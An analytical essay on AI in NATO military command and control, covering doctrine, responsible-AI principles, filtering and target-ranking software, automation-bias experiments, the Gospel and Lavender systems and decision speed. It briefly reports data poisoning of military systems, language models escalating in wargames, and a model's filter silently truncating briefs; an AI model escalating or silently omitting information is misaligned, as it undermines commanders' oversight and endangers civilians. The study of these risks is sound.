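AJP-5 mentions AI in its annex on future planning. The annex is about multi-domain operations, in which a force coordinates its activities on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace with one another and with civilian activities. It covers each of NATO's joint functions in turn. In the two paragraphs on command and control, NATO writes that commanders develop plans, organise forces and assign responsibilities, and that aligning activities across the domains will be complex. These paragraphs do not mention AI, although they would have been an obvious place to recommend that machines take over coordination, given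 how difficult NATO expects it to be.

The references to AI come under other headings. Under "information", NATO asks planners to consider the degree, areas and focus of the use of AI and machine learning for decision-making. The same entry appears word for word under "strategic communications", the work of coordinating NATO's messages with its actions. Under "targeting", planners should consider how to integrate AI tools for targeting support that draw on the alliance's "digital backbone", its shared infrastructure for data and networks.

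These are only checklist entries, and NATO does not explain what the tools may do, how reliable they have to be or who should check their output. The entries do show where NATO expects to use AI. The line that appears twice concerns decision-making, and the other concerns targeting, in a paragraph that begins with commanders selecting targets. Both uses are at least as close to command as to control, whereas the popular division would put AI mainly in control. If the annex gives AI any role, it is to help people make decisions, some of which belong to commanders.

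According to the annex, cyberspace planners should also identify the weaknesses of multinational automated systems, including their exposure to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a system relies on. If an enemy did this to the software that looks for bridging trucks, the software might report that a road was empty when trucks were on it.

None of this is evidence of settled practice. NATO explains in a footnote that its Military Committee has endorsed the concept of multi-domain operations, but that the annex still treats putting it into practice as contingent.

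### NATO's principles for responsible AI

NATO deals with AI more directly in its policy than in these parts of its doctrine. In October 2021, allied defence ministers adopted an AI strategy that commits the allies to six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance revised the strategy in July 2024, keeping these principles and taking account of newer technology such as generative AI.

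The principle of responsibility and accountability calls for appropriate judgement and care in developing and using AI, and for clear human responsibility. Governability means that an AI application serves its intended functions and allows appropriate interaction between people and the machine. People must also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

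Both principles apply whether an application serves command or control, so they cover software that reschedules fuel convoys as well as software that drafts courses of action. A headquarters could not justify a scheduling program that nobody can stop by saying that it only does control. Like the sentence about automation in AJP-3, the policy makes a human responsible, and it adds that people need to be able to intervene.

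The principles cover understanding, through explainability and traceability, and power over the system, through governability. Both are part of the definition of meaningful human control, but none of the six principles is specifically about time. "Appropriate" interaction could be interpreted as requiring enough time, but commanders short of time could as easily interpret it otherwise. The principles are also political commitments, not law, and they leave the allies a lot of room to decide what is appropriate.

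### What doctrine assigns and what it leaves open

The wording of NATO doctrine reserves command for humans. A commander is an individual, command authority belongs to a member of the armed forces, and command is a human activity. However, this wording does more to keep a human in command than to ensure that the human exercises judgement. Someone who adopts whatever option the software ranks first still holds command as the glossary defines it. Only the description in paragraph 1.38, which emphasises deliberateness, creativity and will, gives a reason to think that something is wrong with this.

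NATO's passages on command and control do not assign control to AI. They call command a human activity, but two paragraphs later they define control without calling it human, and they then allow others to execute control on the commander's behalf. One could infer from this wording that control is assigned to AI. That interpretation has some merit, because software, like a staff, can work within guidelines that the commander sets.

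But this argument relies on what the doctrine leaves unsaid, and much of the wording counts against it. Control is itself an authority and comes with responsibility for implementing orders. The person who exercises it is a commander, who, according to AJP-01, combines it with leadership and command authority. When NATO mentions automation and responsibility together, it makes a human responsible for command and control as a whole.

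The texts support a distinction between holding an authority and doing the work that goes with it better than they support a division of command and control between humans and machines. The commander holds the authority for both command and control. Other people do much of the work of control and much of the preparation for the commander's decisions. AJP-3's account of command and control neither forbids them to use AI for this work nor requires it. Commentators who divide the functions between humans and machines may be right about what would work, but the division is their own proposal, not one the allies agreed to in these texts.

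The difference matters when software makes corrections. Suppose a program monitors the reserve brigade on its way to the river, detects that shelling has cratered the road and sends the brigade through a town that the commander had hoped to keep out of the fighting. Under AJP-3, the commander holds both the authority and the responsibility for the new route. Under the AI principles, somebody should have been able to stop the program. It is less clear whether an officer had to approve the route before the brigade moved. That depends on whether the change adjusted the brigade's task, which is part of command and needs a human decision, or corrected its course, which is part of control. AJP-3 does not specify who has to make corrections of course, so a commander who wants an officer to approve them first will have to order it.

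## Which functions are kept for humans and which are given to AI

The rule that humans command while AI does the work of control goes back largely to two Canadian defence scientists, Carol McCann and Ross Pigeau, who wanted to fix the definitions of "command" and "control". NATO doctrine itself does not divide the two between people and machines.

### From two definitions to a division of labour

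In 1993, a defence institute in Toronto asked McCann and Pigeau to set up a research programme on command and control. After a year of reading and interviewing commanders, they concluded that hardly anyone agreed on what the terms meant and that NATO's own definitions were circular. In a 1999 paper, which van Rijn and colleagues quote, they defined command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish a mission" and control as the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk.

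Pigeau and McCann's *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002) counts rules of engagement, regulations and even the chain of command as control, along with equipment. Controlling means carrying out existing procedures, monitoring them and adjusting them according to plan. Commanding means creating new procedures and plans, starting and stopping them, and changing them when something unexpected happens. A soldier with a rifle is commanding when deciding when to open fire, and controlling when watching where the shots land and correcting the aim. If somebody else tells the soldier exactly when to start and stop firing, that person commands and the soldier only controls.

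Under Pigeau and McCann's definitions, anyone in a force can command. A private who has lost contact with the unit and improvises is commanding, even with nobody to give orders to, while an officer who passes on an order unchanged is only controlling. Pigeau and McCann also hold that most acts, including decisions, mix the two. The definitions therefore apply to acts rather than jobs, and one person may switch between commanding and controlling many times in an hour.

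Pigeau and McCann's distinction between command and control could easily become one between people and machines, and they had partly drawn it that way themselves. Their *Redefining Command and Control* (2000) summarises an earlier paper of theirs by describing command as "human will" and control as "technology". This is much narrower than their 2002 account, in which control includes personnel.

In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) associate command with creativity, flexibility and leadership, and control with rules, predictability and standardisation. They expect AI to affect control first, while command remains mainly human "for now". This is plausible if control really is rule-bound, because computers are good at following rules. But Balis and O'Neill call their own distinction "rather too neat", since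 AI that moves further into control will also shape command decisions. They compare this to a modern car, in which the driver is in command until the wheels lose their grip, and the electronics then take over until the car is stable again.

Van Rijn and colleagues, writing for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence in 2025, repeat Balis and O'Neill's description of the pair almost word for word but leave out the warning that it is too neat. They recommend that commanders keep their authority and the final decision while AI helps across the whole decision cycle, from gathering data to assessing results. By 2025, a 1999 account of two ways people act had become a rule about which jobs to give to machines.

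### Sorting the functions

NATO headquarters already give some staff work to AI. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI FELIX, a program that reads hundreds of incoming documents a day, labels them and forwards them to the right teams. The command says this cut processing time by 80%. A second program, AIDA, uses NATO's files to answer staff officers' questions and cites the documents it used. A third project is meant to search reports and open sources around the clock for faint signs of a threat to the alliance.

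None of these authors gives a full list of functions, but their examples add up to roughly this division:

| Function | Usual place | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | Human | Troops give their trust to a person, partly because that person shares their hardships. |
| Setting intent | Human | Someone has to choose what the operation is for. Software works within a frame that people set. |
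| Accepting risk | Human | A commander may knowingly send people into danger, a power that governments give to officers. |
| Deciding | Human | The decision commits the force, and the person who answers for it should make it. |
| Answering for the result | Human | A program cannot accept blame or punishment. |
| Collecting | AI | Sensors produce more than people can watch or read. |
| Fusing | AI | Software can match reports from many sources and find links that analysts miss. |
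| Forecasting | AI | Software can extrapolate from past data, and a forecast commits nobody to anything. |
| Scheduling | AI | The rules are clear and the goal is measurable, such as fuel arriving before the tanks run dry. |
| Coordinating | AI | Many movements have to fit together at once, mostly under procedures agreed beforehand. |
| Monitoring | AI | Software does not tire, and it can report a change without waiting for someone to ask. |
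| Generating courses of action | Neither | It is laborious preparation, but it also calls for invention. |
| Nominating and ranking targets | Neither | Recognising an object is routine, but ranking it depends on what the mission needs. |
| Deciding what reaches the commander | Neither | It looks like clerical work, but it determines what the commander can take into account. |

Drafting courses of action is the task that most clearly fails to fit the division between human command and machine-supported control. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by US Army researchers, describes a suite of programs that would create, analyse and compare plans at the same time. People would state objectives, forbid certain moves, correct the drafts and make the final choice. The paper presents a vision of the future and does not report a trial. Balis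 and O'Neill also expect AI to build and compare courses of action. Yet under Pigeau and McCann's definitions, making a new plan is part of command. If software drafts the options in the river case and nobody thinks of wrecking the road before the trucks reach the water, the commander loses that option without having rejected it.

When AI ranks targets, how much of the decision stays with the commander depends largely on how precise the commander's instructions are. Van Rijn and colleagues describe systems that detect targets, nominate them and rank them by threat and mission objectives. If the commander has ranked bridging equipment above ammunition depots, and depots above radio masts, a program that sorts targets in that order is applying a rule. But commanders rarely foresee every comparison. When the program has to weigh a half-loaded bridging truck against a full depot beside a school,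 its ranking depends on weightings that a programmer or staff officer chose, perhaps without this case in mind.

Van Rijn and colleagues themselves ask who decides what information the commander sees, and whether heavy filtering might dull a commander's intuition. They answer that commanders should tell their staffs how much detail they want. This settles how much information commanders get, but not which reports are relevant. AI FELIX does a harmless version of this sorting when it routes letters to teams. In the river case, the same sorting would determine whether the commander hears about the trucks.

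### The case for the division

The argument behind the division has three premises:

1. Command consists of judgement and responsibility that only persons can bear.
2. AI can perform the functions of control without exercising that judgement.
3. The commander can assess the output of those functions in time.

Therefore, AI may perform the functions of control while command stays human.

The third premise matters because even software that exercises no command judgement can be wrong. If nobody can notice the mistake before acting, the commander's decision rests on it.

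The argument for giving routine work to AI is strong. According to Balis and O'Neill, commanders currently spend a lot of time and attention finding out where their own units are and what supplies they have. Software could track this continuously and report only what has changed. Balis and O'Neill also report that a British armoured brigade, testing AI on an operational deployment, completed parts of its planning process ten times faster. That figure comes from an interview with the British Army's chief data officer and measures speed, not the quality of the plans. A commander who no longer has to chase fuel reports has more time to think about the enemy, so automating control could leave more time for command.

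The best argument for the division is that headquarters already divide work this way among people. A head of intelligence who predicts where the enemy will cross has not taken command. Commanders cannot check everything their staffs tell them or directly observe an officer's reasoning, so they rely on the officer's training and record, and on asking questions. Balis and O'Neill point out that commanders have trusted fallible humans for millennia, and they warn against setting an impossibly high bar for technology. It is therefore not a good objection to AI if it would equally rule out a human staff.

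However, the comparison with staff officers does not show that a decision can be prepared without judgement, which premise 2 depends on. Staff officers use judgement all day on the commander's behalf, for instance when they decide that a report is too unreliable to pass on. Their example shows that someone can prepare a decision, judgement included, without taking over the authority to make it. Anyone who wants to replace the staff with software also has to argue that the software's substitute for judgement is good enough, or that the commander will notice when it is not.

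Unlike software, a staff officer can also be held to account for a careless estimate and can object to a plan that nobody asked them to review. Staff work is full of repetition, group discussion and restatement, which can look like waste. McDowell and colleagues propose that these habits evolved because they help people under stress to understand and trust one another well enough to work toward the same goal, and they warn that new technology often replaces these habits. They offer no experiment to support this, but it is plausible. A planner who receives a finished plan from a machine knows that the reserve is supposed to stay back, but not what would justify moving it. An hour spent arguing about the reserve would have taught them that, and they could then act sensibly when the radio fails.

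Balis and O'Neill want future commanders to gain experience in headquarters, and they note that smaller headquarters will have to keep enough posts for this. If software did all the staff work, the next generation of human commanders might never have learned how to judge a plan.

### Is command human by nature, by law or by choice?

Pigeau and McCann hold that command is human by nature. They write that only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the drive to turn a satisfactory performance into an outstanding one. They present this as a fundamental assumption and build it into their definition of command as an expression of *human* will. Under this definition, a machine that did a commander's work would not be said to command, so the definition cannot serve as evidence that machines are unable to do that work.

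The claim about creativity was more convincing in 2002 than it is now. NATO Allied Command Transformation has used generative AI to play both sides in strategic wargames. Playing a wargame falls well short of commanding a force, but creativity is an ability, and there is no obvious reason a machine could not acquire enough of it.

Responsibility is different because it does not depend on skill. In December 2020, the US Air Force flew a U-2 spy plane on which an algorithm called ARTUµ controlled the sensors and tactical navigation while a human pilot flew the aircraft. Balis and O'Neill report that Will Roper, then the service's head of acquisition, called the algorithm the "mission commander" and the final decision authority in the team. ARTUµ may well have made the final decisions about the sensors, but if they had led to disaster, no court martial could have tried it, and punishing it would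 have been meaningless. At least with the kinds of machines that exist today, only humans can answer for a decision, even one made by a machine.

The law also requires a responsible person. Governments give commanders their legal authority, including the power to enforce obedience. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, members of independent militias qualify as prisoners of war only if, among other conditions, their commander is "a person responsible for his subordinates". The International Criminal Court, which can try commanders for crimes they failed to prevent, has jurisdiction only over natural persons. These rules ensure there is somebody to hold responsible, but they do not specify how much of the thinking that person has to do. States could change the rules, although not easily.

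That leaves much to choice. Balis and O'Neill suggest that a headquarters could assign tasks to AI by default and use people only where law, policy or ethics requires them or where they do the task better. Policy and ethics depend on what people decide to value, and people may not stay better at a task. Van Rijn and colleagues write that AI systems "could" serve as decision-makers but that the part of decision-making that depends on qualities nobody can measure "should" remain the commander's prerogative. They would not need to recommend this if machines were incapable of deciding. Laird (2026), in *Who Really Commands?*, a commentary on a series of articles by Murielle Delaporte, likewise argues that the choices armed forces make now will determine whether AI multiplies human judgement or replaces it. Delaporte's example is that officers will stop using their initiative if training exercises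 reward them for following the machine's recommendation, whatever the doctrine on command.

Premise 1 is therefore true of responsibility, by nature and by law, but it is much less certain that only persons can exercise the judgement. Armed forces can choose to keep that judgement human, and they can reverse that choice. Balis and O'Neill expect pressure to reverse it, because if one side uses AI to speed up its decisions, the other will feel that it must follow.

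There is nevertheless a good reason to keep authority and responsibility together. Pigeau and McCann measure command by competency, authority and responsibility, and argue that these should be in balance. An automated system with the power to act has authority without responsibility, which they call "dangerous command". The human who must still answer for the system has responsibility with too little authority, which they call "ineffectual command". Giving a decision to a machine can create both problems at once. If only a person can answer for a decision, it is fairer and probably safer for that person to actually make it. This argument concerns how armed forces should arrange command, and it would hold even if a machine could judge as well as a general.

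### Objections to the other two premises

Several objections concern premise 2, that AI can do the work of control without exercising the judgement that belongs to command. One is that filtering reports or ranking targets requires judging what matters. Balis and O'Neill ask whether a person who orders a lethal strike after algorithms have found, sifted and interpreted the data really has more say than if a machine had made the whole decision. They call the idea that AI merely assists a "reassuring illusion". Another objection follows from Pigeau and McCann's account, in which a task can change from control to command when something unexpected happens. For example, scheduling fuel convoys is routine control, but it can become command if there is only enough fuel for one of two brigades and someone has to choose between them.

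Other objections concern premise 3, that the commander can assess the output in time. Balis and O'Neill expect that if AI speeds up the decision cycle enough, people will monitor decisions rather than make them. Software that explains its output may not help much, because a convincing explanation can be false. Automation bias makes such errors harder to catch. Van Rijn and colleagues think that commanders who cannot verify an unusual recommendation may instead ignore it, even if it is right.

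Omitted reports are a problem for both premises. When a program leaves out a report, that is in effect a judgment that the report is unimportant, and a commander cannot assess a report that never arrived.

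## Whether processing information can be separated from deciding

The division between human command and machine-supported control assumes that AI can process information without exercising the judgement that belongs to a commander. This is easy to accept for a program that adds up fuel stocks, but much harder for programs that select reports, label their contents and propose plans. Each step narrows what the commander can decide, usually before the commander has seen any of the information.

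### What the commander never sees

Suppose the program that filters reports in the river case ranks them by how closely they resemble the opening moves of past attacks. A report of the bridging trucks, which a drone filmed at night on a minor road, ranks fortieth, and the morning brief has room for ten. The commander doesn't see it and sends the reserve brigade elsewhere. The mistake is very hard to notice because nobody has overruled the commander and every sentence in the brief is true.

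Language models often make mistakes of this kind. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty of them on mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of at most 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten crises, and another language model marked the briefs against them. Four planners also marked a sample of the briefs, and that model agreed with the majority of the planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another.

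The best model got 62% of the items right. Of the models' failures to include something the experts required, 60% were outright omissions and less than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, although automatic keyword sorting left 28% unclassified. The models met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33% when a planner would have to infer it. They did worst on the commander's critical information requirements, meeting 31%. A filter built on such a model would be weakest at its main task, recognising what matters. However, the benchmark contains no briefs written by people, so it does not show that a human staff would have done better.

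A supplier can also filter information unintentionally. In nine cases, all concerning the same two crises, the content filter of one commercial model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut a brief off mid-sentence without a refusal message. A headquarters that relied on this model would have lost most of its analysis of those crises because of a rule that no officer had written.

### Labels and thresholds

Software that looks for bridging trucks typically gives each object a score for how closely it resembles the examples people labelled during training. People have to choose the categories, decide which examples belong in them, and set the score above which the software reports an object. The red symbol on the common operational picture doesn't show these choices, and later steps treat it as a fact. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes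 automating most of this planning for South Korea's forces. It warns that friendly plans depend heavily on what planners expect the enemy to do. If the early analysis is wrong, the plans built on it may fail.

A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer objects but misses more targets. In an invented example, a drone observes 1,000 objects, 50 of which are lawful targets. With a loose threshold, the software finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950 objects. With a strict one, it finds 70% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

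| Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 45 | 5 | 19 | 30% |
| Strict | 35 | 15 | about 5 | 12% |

Almost a third of the flags are wrong because the 2% error rate applies to 950 objects, while the 90% rate applies to only 50.

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one finds ten more targets and adds about fourteen wrong flags. Engineers cannot settle on technical grounds whether this is a good trade. The loose threshold may be right if the targets are rocket launchers about to fire on a city and most of the other objects are abandoned vehicles, but probably not if the other objects are buses. Because missed targets endanger the commander's own troops and wrong flags endanger civilians, whoever sets the threshold has accepted a risk on the commander's behalf, even a programmer who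 thought of it as a technical setting.

The right threshold also depends on where the drone flies. If the same drone, with unchanged software, flies over a town where only 10 of 1,000 objects are lawful targets, the loose threshold yields 9 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so more than two thirds of the flags are wrong.

A careful officer might reject most of the 19 wrong flags before they lead to strikes. But the officer reviews only what the software has flagged, which excludes the 5 missed targets, or 15 under the strict threshold. Review therefore protects civilians from wrong flags much better than it protects troops from missed targets.

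### Options by the hundred

Commanders usually choose from the options in front of them, so whoever prepares the options strongly influences the choice. In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, in which software developers built planning tools and the organisers compared their output with that of human staff. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second experiment people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all of the software's plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor for the weather, and subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones.

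The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives a more favourable account, in which the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, adjusting an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is encouraging for the developers, but it also means that the tool's error rate depended heavily on a single choice in the code.

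The third experiment produced the best evidence for machine-made options. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable, compared with 48% of those that people produced in about 19 minutes. If half of human plans are unworkable, a commander who insists on human plans is not obviously safer. But the comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance, and Henley gives no sample sizes. The organisers also had to add weather effects by hand because their simulation could not fully include them, and weather caused the one error that Claude had described.

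A viable plan is one that a force could carry out, but it may not be the one the commander would want. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 plans, so a person or a program has to pick a handful, perhaps by speed, fuel or expected losses. That selection could remove a slower plan that keeps the fighting out of a town before the commander sees it.

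The options can also all share the same bias. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame experiment in which five models acted for countries in a simulated 14-day crisis and chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

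Both findings concern models that are now old, and playing a country in a game is a different task from drafting options for a commander. Differences between models may be a more lasting problem. *AI Arms and Influence* also describes tournaments of a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and the paper reports striking parallels in a newer generation of models. A headquarters that chooses a supplier may therefore also be choosing how aggressive its options will be. A commander who receives five options from one model cannot easily tell that another model would have offered different ones.

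### Whether people catch the errors

Even so, one could defend the division by arguing that a trained officer will notice when the software is wrong. Experiments on automation bias test part of this claim.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

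People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may think they understand it without knowing where it fails. If they are right, a short introductory course for staff officers might do more harm than good, though the figures don't show how often the AI misled people. They measure reliance on the AI by counting every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

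In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for skill and background, Kahn and colleagues estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of civilians' answers followed it.

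This is good news for armed forces, but it is less clear that military training explains it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, about what guessing would achieve. Someone guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this difference, but the cadets also volunteered, knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

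Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues classify this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it deserves trust. The figure probably exaggerates the problem because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer was already correct and so had no reason to change it.

People can die when a crew trusts an automated system too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to the deaths, as did a habit of relying on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues give the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the aircraft.

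Participants in the West Point experiment could change an answer only after receiving advice, so it could not test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. A bad filter causes this kind of error, so the cadets' good results do not show whether they would have noticed the missing report about the trucks. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Improving a filter would make its mistakes rarer but might also make officers less likely to catch those that remain.

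### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known case of this problem involves two systems that the Israeli military has used in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen 2025), a report for Denmark's Centre for Military Studies, describes them mainly from press accounts. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other fixed objects as targets, while Lavender identifies people as possible targets. According to the report, Gospel can produce 200 targets in ten days, while 25 to 30 analysts would need about 200 days to produce as many. A group that includes a legal adviser, an intelligence officer and a munitions expert then considers each of Gospel's recommendations.

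In April 2024, the magazine +972 published the claims of anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics of a militant they matched, and as many as 37,000 people were on its list at one point. The data behind it included some civil defence workers. The article, as excerpted by Longreads (2024), describes officers as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. Ynetnews reports the sources' claim that the military approved extensive use of Lavender after checking a random sample and finding it 90% accurate.

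The Israeli military disputes this in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and says analysts must independently verify each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who likewise call the use of such tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting.

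Kahn and colleagues offer another interpretation in a footnote, based on later reporting by the Washington Post. They think the account of officers having only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted.

If the anonymous officers are right, the people who approved strikes had the power to refuse but neither the time nor the understanding to use it well. Trabucco and Larsen doubt that 20 seconds of checking would satisfy the idea behind requiring human action. The software's categories and the cut-off score would have determined who became a target. An error rate of one in ten on a list of 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were there by mistake. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes the claim that the military considered this rate tolerable. That would have been a human judgement,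 but one made once for the whole list rather than for each person on it.

If the military is right, human control could be meaningful, provided that the analysts' checks are independent in practice. An analyst who consults the same sources that put a name into the database will tend to confirm it. Data quality matters too. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza, not all for the same purpose, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Even a database that only cross-references sources lists some people as operatives and leaves others out, which affects whom the analysts examine.

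If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders exercised control in advance by choosing how much error to accept. Critics of a 10% error rate would then be objecting to the commanders' judgement rather than to a lack of it, since a decision under human control can still be terrible.

The public evidence does not show which account is true. One relies on unnamed sources and another on the word of a party to the war, and the practice may have varied between units and from month to month. But all the accounts describe software helping to determine whom or what people considered attacking, so none supports the idea that processing and deciding were neatly separate.

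### How far the replies reach

Human staffs also filter and frame information, and they are fallible: only 48% of the human plans in the Air Force's experiment were viable. Software even has an advantage, because its threshold is a number that people can write down and question, whereas an analyst's threshold may vary with recent experience. This is a good argument against the view that command stops being human as soon as software selects the reports.

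But this reply undermines the premise it was meant to defend, because human staffs use judgement when they filter information. Trabucco and Larsen note that the software frames the military problem and its possible solutions as well as processing data, and that nobody may be able to trace how it reached them. Errors also spread more widely with software, because ten analysts have different habits and one may notice the trucks that the others missed, while a program that misses them will do so on every screen that runs it.

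Another reply is that commanders can set the thresholds themselves. This works well when the choice comes down to a few numbers whose consequences the commander understands. A commander who has seen the table above can choose the strict setting near a town and the loose one on an empty road, and the software then applies the commander's own judgement. For routine work such as fuel schedules, where people can state the rule and errors soon show up, this may be enough.

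It works less well for the rest of the system. The percentages in the table come from tests, and they may be wrong against an enemy who has started to paint bridging trucks like timber lorries. A threshold also can't correct a badly defined category. If the training examples count civil defence workers as militants, a stricter threshold shortens the list, but civil defence workers can still appear on it. A language model that drafts courses of action has no single setting for how much weight it gives to civilians or how readily it escalates. Commanders can give it instructions, but they have to test it to find out how well it follows them.

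Headquarters can also require rival analyses and structured dissent. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and mission command, warns that poorly integrated AI may promote a narrow interpretation of the situation and reduce the diversity of options. A red team could counter this directly by asking why no option involves wrecking the road, or whether the supposed bridging truck is a timber lorry.

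In detection, a second program can provide the rival analysis. Suppose the headquarters runs the two settings from the example as separate programs whose mistakes are independent. If it accepts whatever either program flags, it finds about 48 or 49 of the 50 targets but also flags about 24 other objects. If it requires both to agree, it flags almost no other objects but finds only 31 or 32 targets. Somebody still has to choose between these rules, and so must again decide which risk to accept.

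The assumption of independence is also optimistic. In MA-Bench, all the models did better on stated facts than on inferred judgements, and omissions made up nearly the same share of failures for each model. A second language model may therefore leave out much the same things as the first. Having people search what the software has discarded is a better check, but it takes a lot of work. With the loose threshold, the software leaves 936 objects unflagged, including the 5 missed targets. An officer who examined 100 of these objects at random would have about a 43% chance of finding at least one missed target.

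Dissenters therefore need access to the raw reports and some idea of where to look. A red team that receives only the morning brief can argue about the ten reports in it, but it has no reason to ask about the trucks.

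## Whether human command survives fast decision cycles

An officer needs time to search the discarded reports for the missing trucks. The division between human command and machine-supported control assumes that commanders can assess what software gives them before they have to act. This assumption may fail if a single decision leaves a person too little time to think, or if there are too many decisions for the people available. Writers often call both problems "machine speed", but they have different causes and remedies.

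### Fifteen seconds for one decision, ninety for each of many

Suppose a missile flies towards a headquarters at 900 metres per second and the radar detects it 45 kilometres away. It will arrive in 50 seconds. If the system needs 10 seconds to classify the object and the interceptor needs 25 to reach it, a person has 15 seconds to decide whether to fire.

Extra officers would not help, because they would not lengthen the 15 seconds available. A better radar would help slightly, since each additional kilometre of range adds about 1.1 seconds. Software that classified the object in 2 seconds would leave the person 23 seconds. But if a hill hides the missile until it is 31.5 kilometres away, the machines need all of the remaining 35 seconds, and waiting for a person to approve the shot would make it too late.

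Suppose that software in the same headquarters recommends 80 targets an hour. An officer needs six minutes to review each one properly, which includes looking at the footage, checking how old the intelligence is and finding out who lives next door. That makes 480 minutes of work every hour, so the headquarters needs eight reviewers. If it has two, they can spend only 90 seconds on each recommendation.

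None of these targets has to be urgent. The two officers could keep spending six minutes on each recommendation, but 480 would be left waiting after an eight-hour shift. The headquarters could also find six more officers or set the software to recommend fewer targets. Unlike the speed of an incoming missile, volume pressure is therefore partly a matter of choice.

### Air defence

Military crews had to make decisions in very little time long before modern AI. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew within range of enemy aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification. In 2003, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and relied too much on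 a system that was wrong.

These cases show that a person can have the final say and still lack the time or calm to use it well. They don't support a general rule of trusting either the machine or the human, because deferring to the machine would probably have saved the airliner, while doubting it might have saved the three people who died in the Patriot accidents.

Air defence can also fail for reasons other than slow approval. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, US and partner forces intercepted most of the Iranian attacks, but nobody detected this drone. Letting a machine fire without approval would not have stopped it.

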